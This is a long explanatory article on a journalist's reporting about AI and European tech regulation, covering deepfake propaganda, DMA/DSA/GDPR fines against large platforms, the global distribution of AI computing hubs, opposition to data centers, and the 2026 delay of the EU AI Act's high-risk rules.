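Satariano's other AI stories from these two years were about propaganda, business and state power. On February 8, 2023, The Japan Times ran his article on videos with AI-generated presenters distributed by pro-China bot accounts. Its summary calls them the first known use of deepfake video in a "state-aligned" information campaign, a term that doesn't mean Beijing ordered the videos. The AI Act later introduced a labeling requirement, but anonymous propagandists are unlikely to obey it.

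In April 2024 The Japan Times ran Satariano's article on Mistral, the start-up at the center of the dispute over general-purpose models. The headline called Mistral Europe's AI "champion", and the summary described it as a "formidable contender" against American and Chinese giants. The "champion" label was slightly awkward because Mistral had major American investors. Meyer reported in the week of the AI Act deal that the company had raised €385 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by two American investment firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed.

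The article on Saudi Arabia followed in May. The country had long invested in other people's technology companies, and it was now building an industry of its own. It was spending on conferences, research, and the specialized chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models. This put it in the middle of the contest between the United States and China.

The VioGén and deepfake stories were mainly about faulty public systems and disinformation. Police surveillance was among the last issues that the AI Act's negotiators settled. Loss of control over advanced AI, meaning systems that people can no longer correct or shut down, is not the stated subject of any of the six articles from 2023 and 2024 on The Japan Times' list. The closest is a March 2024 story about Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of putting profit ahead of the public good. But six articles chosen by another newspaper are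 far too few to show that Satariano ignored the subject. The AI Act, which he was covering, also addresses it, and its preamble lists problems of human control and models that copy themselves as examples of systemic risk.

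## Enforcement, computing power and Europe's delay of its AI rules, 2025 and 2026

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act already applied in full. The Commission had to decide how strictly to enforce them against American companies that Trump sympathized with. The early signs were mixed. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the Commission had just withdrawn a proposed law on civil liability for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had also promised to ease some reporting requirements for developers of general-purpose AI. She said Europe was reducing bureaucracy for its own reasons and denied that it was giving in to pressure from Washington.

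Satariano's articles from that spring repeatedly mentioned the risk of a fight with Trump, judging by the headlines and summary lines on Prowly. A March headline about Apple and Google ended with "Risking Trump's Ire". In early April he reported that regulators were considering fining Elon Musk's X more than $1 billion and had weighed the risk of antagonizing Musk and Trump.

### What became of the cases

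| Company | Law | What regulators objected to | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | DMA | Stopping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store | €500 million, April 2025 |
| Meta | DMA | Making users choose between personalized ads and a paid subscription | €200 million, April 2025 |
| TikTok | GDPR | Letting staff in China reach European users' data without adequate protection | €530 million, May 2025 |
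| X | DSA | Misleading blue check marks, and poor access to advertising records and research data | €120 million, December 2025 |
| Google | DMA | Favoring its own services in Search, and restricting how apps on Google Play steer customers elsewhere | €890 million, July 2026 |

The Apple and Meta fines were the first under the DMA. Each was less than 0.2 percent of the company's annual revenue, while the law allows up to 10 percent. The orders for the companies to change their behavior probably mattered more than the money. Apple revised its App Store terms in June 2025. In December, Meta agreed to offer European users ads that draw on less of their personal data. Both companies challenged the decisions in court.

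X's fine was about $140 million, according to The New York Times (2025), less than a seventh of the sum in Satariano's April article. That article reported what officials were considering, so the smaller fine doesn't make it wrong. The December decision also did not cover how X handles illegal content, which the Commission was still investigating. Fear of Trump may also have reduced the fine, but the amount alone can't show that.

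Later that month the Trump administration barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of advancing "foreign censorship" through the DSA. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had announced the AI Act deal. The other four ran nonprofit groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, although French Tech Journal's *Europe's AI Reckoning* (2026) describes all five as officials.

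TikTok's case carried less risk of a quarrel with Washington because Ireland's data protection authority handled it and the company's owner was Chinese. Under the GDPR, a company that lets employees abroad open a European user's file has transferred the data, even if the file never leaves a European server. It may do so only if the data stays about as well protected as in the EU. The Irish investigators found that TikTok hadn't shown this was true in China, where the state has broad surveillance powers. TikTok said it would appeal. Late in the inquiry, it had also admitted that some European data had been stored on servers in China after all, and the Irish authority opened a second investigation in July 2025.

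The Google case in Satariano's March 2025 article took another 16 months. The Commission announced a fine against Google on July 23, 2026, and Trump said the next day that the United States would open a trade investigation, according to Perugini in *Europe’s regulatory double bind*. He invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act, which the United States had used to impose tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Such investigations usually take up to a year.

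Part of the difficulty is that the Commission both enforces these laws and negotiates the EU's trade deals. The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik?* reported that Brussels had frozen one Big Tech fine after Trump attacked its digital rules, and quoted a professor, Suzanne Vergnolle, who thought the two jobs could interfere with each other. An independent enforcer would have found it easier to ignore the tariffs, but European exporters would still have suffered the consequences of its decisions.

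### Who has the computing power

In June 2025, Satariano and Paul Mozur, another Times technology correspondent, reported on the countries that have AI chips and the data centers that house them, and the many more that don't. They used new data from Vili Lehdonvirta and other Oxford University researchers.

Companies and governments often keep details of their data centers secret, but cloud companies have to tell customers which chips they can rent and where. The researchers used this information to count the places where large public cloud companies rent out AI chips. The industry calls these places regions, and each usually contains several data centers, so the "AI data centers" in news reports about the study are mostly clusters of buildings.

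They found such hubs in only 32 countries. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) gives the count by owner, with 87 hubs run by US companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European companies. Landymore's *AI Is Turbocharging Global Inequality* gives the count by location, with the European Union first at 28, ahead of the United States at 26 and China at 22.

These figures are consistent. The three groups of companies run 132 hubs in total, and American and Chinese companies run 95 percent of those, which matches TechRepublic's "over 90%". The three locations have 76 hubs, or 58 percent of the total, which matches Landymore's "more than half". So foreign companies run at least 22 of the 28 hubs in the EU, and at least 61 of the 87 American-run hubs are outside the United States.

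The study is good evidence about who owns the AI chips that customers can rent, and in which countries, but poor evidence about how much computing power each country has, because it counts a small hub the same as a huge one. Its count of 28 hubs for Europe and 26 for the United States therefore doesn't show that Europe has more computing power. The study also counts only public cloud hubs, which leaves out university machines and those that companies build for themselves, such as Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, which Landymore says has more than 200,000 chips. Nicolás Wolovick, a professor in Argentina, runs what TechRepublic describes as one of that country's most advanced AI hubs, and he told the Times that he sometimes wanted to cry over how few chips he had.

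The American share of data centers depends heavily on what is counted. Synergy Research Group, which studies the industry, found that nearly 60 percent of the world's 1,244 largest data centers were outside the United States at the end of June 2025. The American share was therefore a little over 40 percent, about double its share of the Oxford hubs. Synergy counted large data centers whether or not they were for AI, and neither count measures chips.

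Most of the people quoted from the Times article wanted more computing power, and some had a commercial interest in it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, warned that Africa could fall further behind. The details from users are more convincing. Engineers at Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, worked early in the morning because the rented servers were faster while American programmers slept. Qhala's founder said that proximity was essential, but the engineers' hours suggest that crowded servers were at least part of the problem. A data center in Nairobi would help with crowding only if Qhala could afford to use it.

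Satariano and Mozur wrote that the shortage had divided the world into countries that rely on China and those that rely on the United States. Suppliers sometimes attach political conditions. According to TechRepublic, an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for chips from Nvidia, the American company that makes most of them. Some African officials, meanwhile, were negotiating with China's Huawei. Another of Satariano's 2025 articles suggests that the dependence isn't entirely one-way. It described how the trade war was affecting ASML, a Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips, and how the company was coping.

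The Oxford numbers are from 2025 and are too old to give exact totals for 2026. Companies then had at least 575 data center projects under way worldwide. The EU planned to invest €200 billion in AI, Brazil had pledged $4 billion, and the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa was leading a $500 million project to build five data centers in Africa. But American and Chinese companies were planning far more construction than anyone else, so their share of ownership has probably not fallen much.

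In June 2026 the US government cut off worldwide access to the most powerful models from Anthropic, an American AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that European politicians had feared such a "kill switch". Access returned on July 1, according to a later analysis on Lawfare. More data centers in Germany or France would not have kept the models available there, because the US restrictions applied to the models themselves.

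*From Mexico to Ireland, Fury Mounts Over a Global A.I. Frenzy* (Mozur, Satariano and Rodríguez Mega, October 2025) looked at countries that were struggling with the data centers they already had. The sites need large amounts of electricity, and water for cooling. In Ireland, they used more than 20 percent of the country's electricity. The article linked data centers to disruptions in Mexico and more than a dozen other countries, including blackouts and water shortages, but was careful to say they had "contributed to or exacerbated" these problems. South Africa, one of its examples, had frequent blackouts long before the AI boom.

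Opposition to data centers has since also grown in the United States. In July 2026 New York became the first state to freeze construction of new data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year, Tech Brew reported.

The data center article, dated October 20, 2025, is the latest that can be firmly credited to Satariano. Lawfare describes him as a Times technology correspondent focused on digital policy, while Prowly calls him the European technology correspondent. Neither page has a date, so the difference may reflect a new job or a shorter description of the old one. There is little on record of him discussing AI or its regulation in his own voice, and his 2017 podcast with Aki Ito was about online privacy.

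### Postponing the AI Act

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its technology laws that included a delay to parts of the AI Act. The aims were to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive, according to *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025).

The Times had covered the change of direction the day before. Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the law firm Cooley, told the newspaper it was "a mind-shift", according to Cooley's notice *Europe Begins Rethinking Its Crackdown on Big Tech* (2025). The notice doesn't name the reporters, so it is unclear from it whether Satariano worked on the story.

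The Commission first wanted the requirements for high-risk systems to apply some months after it confirmed that supporting standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The law the EU adopted has fixed dates instead. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, as the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* points out. It moved the requirements for recruitment, credit, policing and the other listed uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they now start in August 2028. Perugini calls this second delay 24 months, but it is 12, because the AI Act originally set August 2027 for products.

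The main argument for waiting is that the technical standards are missing. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, without saying what that means for software that ranks job applicants. Standards are supposed to turn such phrases into requirements a company can test, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an officially recognized standard. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. By June 2026 it had not recognized any, according to Perugini. Without them, small companies would have found it much harder than large ones to pay lawyers to guess what regulators would accept.

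Perugini also mentions a shortage of approved outside assessors and certification that takes nine to 24 months. These are good reasons to delay the rules for products, which often need an outside assessment. They are weaker reasons for delaying the rules for recruitment or credit software, because the AI Act lets developers assess that software themselves.

Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) defended the proposal as "calibration, not capitulation". The law firm argued that heavy enforcement would not have started immediately, because national authorities still had to hire and train staff and large GDPR fines had come only after long investigations. This argument also weakens the case for delay, since companies had less to fear from the August 2026 deadline if regulators were going to move slowly anyway.

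Supporters of the delay also worried about growth. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe needed sweeping changes, and EU leaders had grown concerned that excessive regulation was holding companies back, according to Semafor's *EU scales back regulations on Big Tech* (2025). The delay gives companies more time but leaves most of the eventual cost in place. MacCarthy and Propp's *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (2025) describes the EU's earlier belief that comprehensive and stable rules would encourage growth. The delay may make planning harder because companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 found the rules less stable than they had expected.

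Rankin (2025), in *European Commission accused of ‘massive rollback’ of digital protections*, reported that critics accused the Commission of "a massive rollback". They objected to more than the delay. The wider package also included a separate bill with changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. Jahangir (2025), in *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?*, reported the Commission's argument that the changes were necessary to make the laws workable in practice.

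The strongest objection to the delay itself is that companies and public authorities already use these systems. Perugini notes that until December 2027 they can do so without the AI Act's risk management and human oversight. The GDPR, discrimination law and the AI Act's outright bans still give people some protection. But the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements start, unless their developers later change the design significantly, so a later start lets more systems qualify. VioGén probably gained little from the delay, even if it legally counts as AI, because public authorities already had until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

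Perugini concludes that public sources can't show how much of the delay came from US pressure and how much from practical problems. Velliet (2026), in a study for the French think tank Ifri, describes a systematic campaign by the Trump administration to deregulate technology in Europe as well as at home. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the DMA, a separate law that the Commission went on enforcing, for 90 percent of the problems in US-EU cooperation on AI. The standards were late, so the Commission would have had a reason to ask for more time even without US pressure.

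The AI Act's disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes did take effect on August 2, 2026, even though the standards for checking compliance with them were also unfinished.
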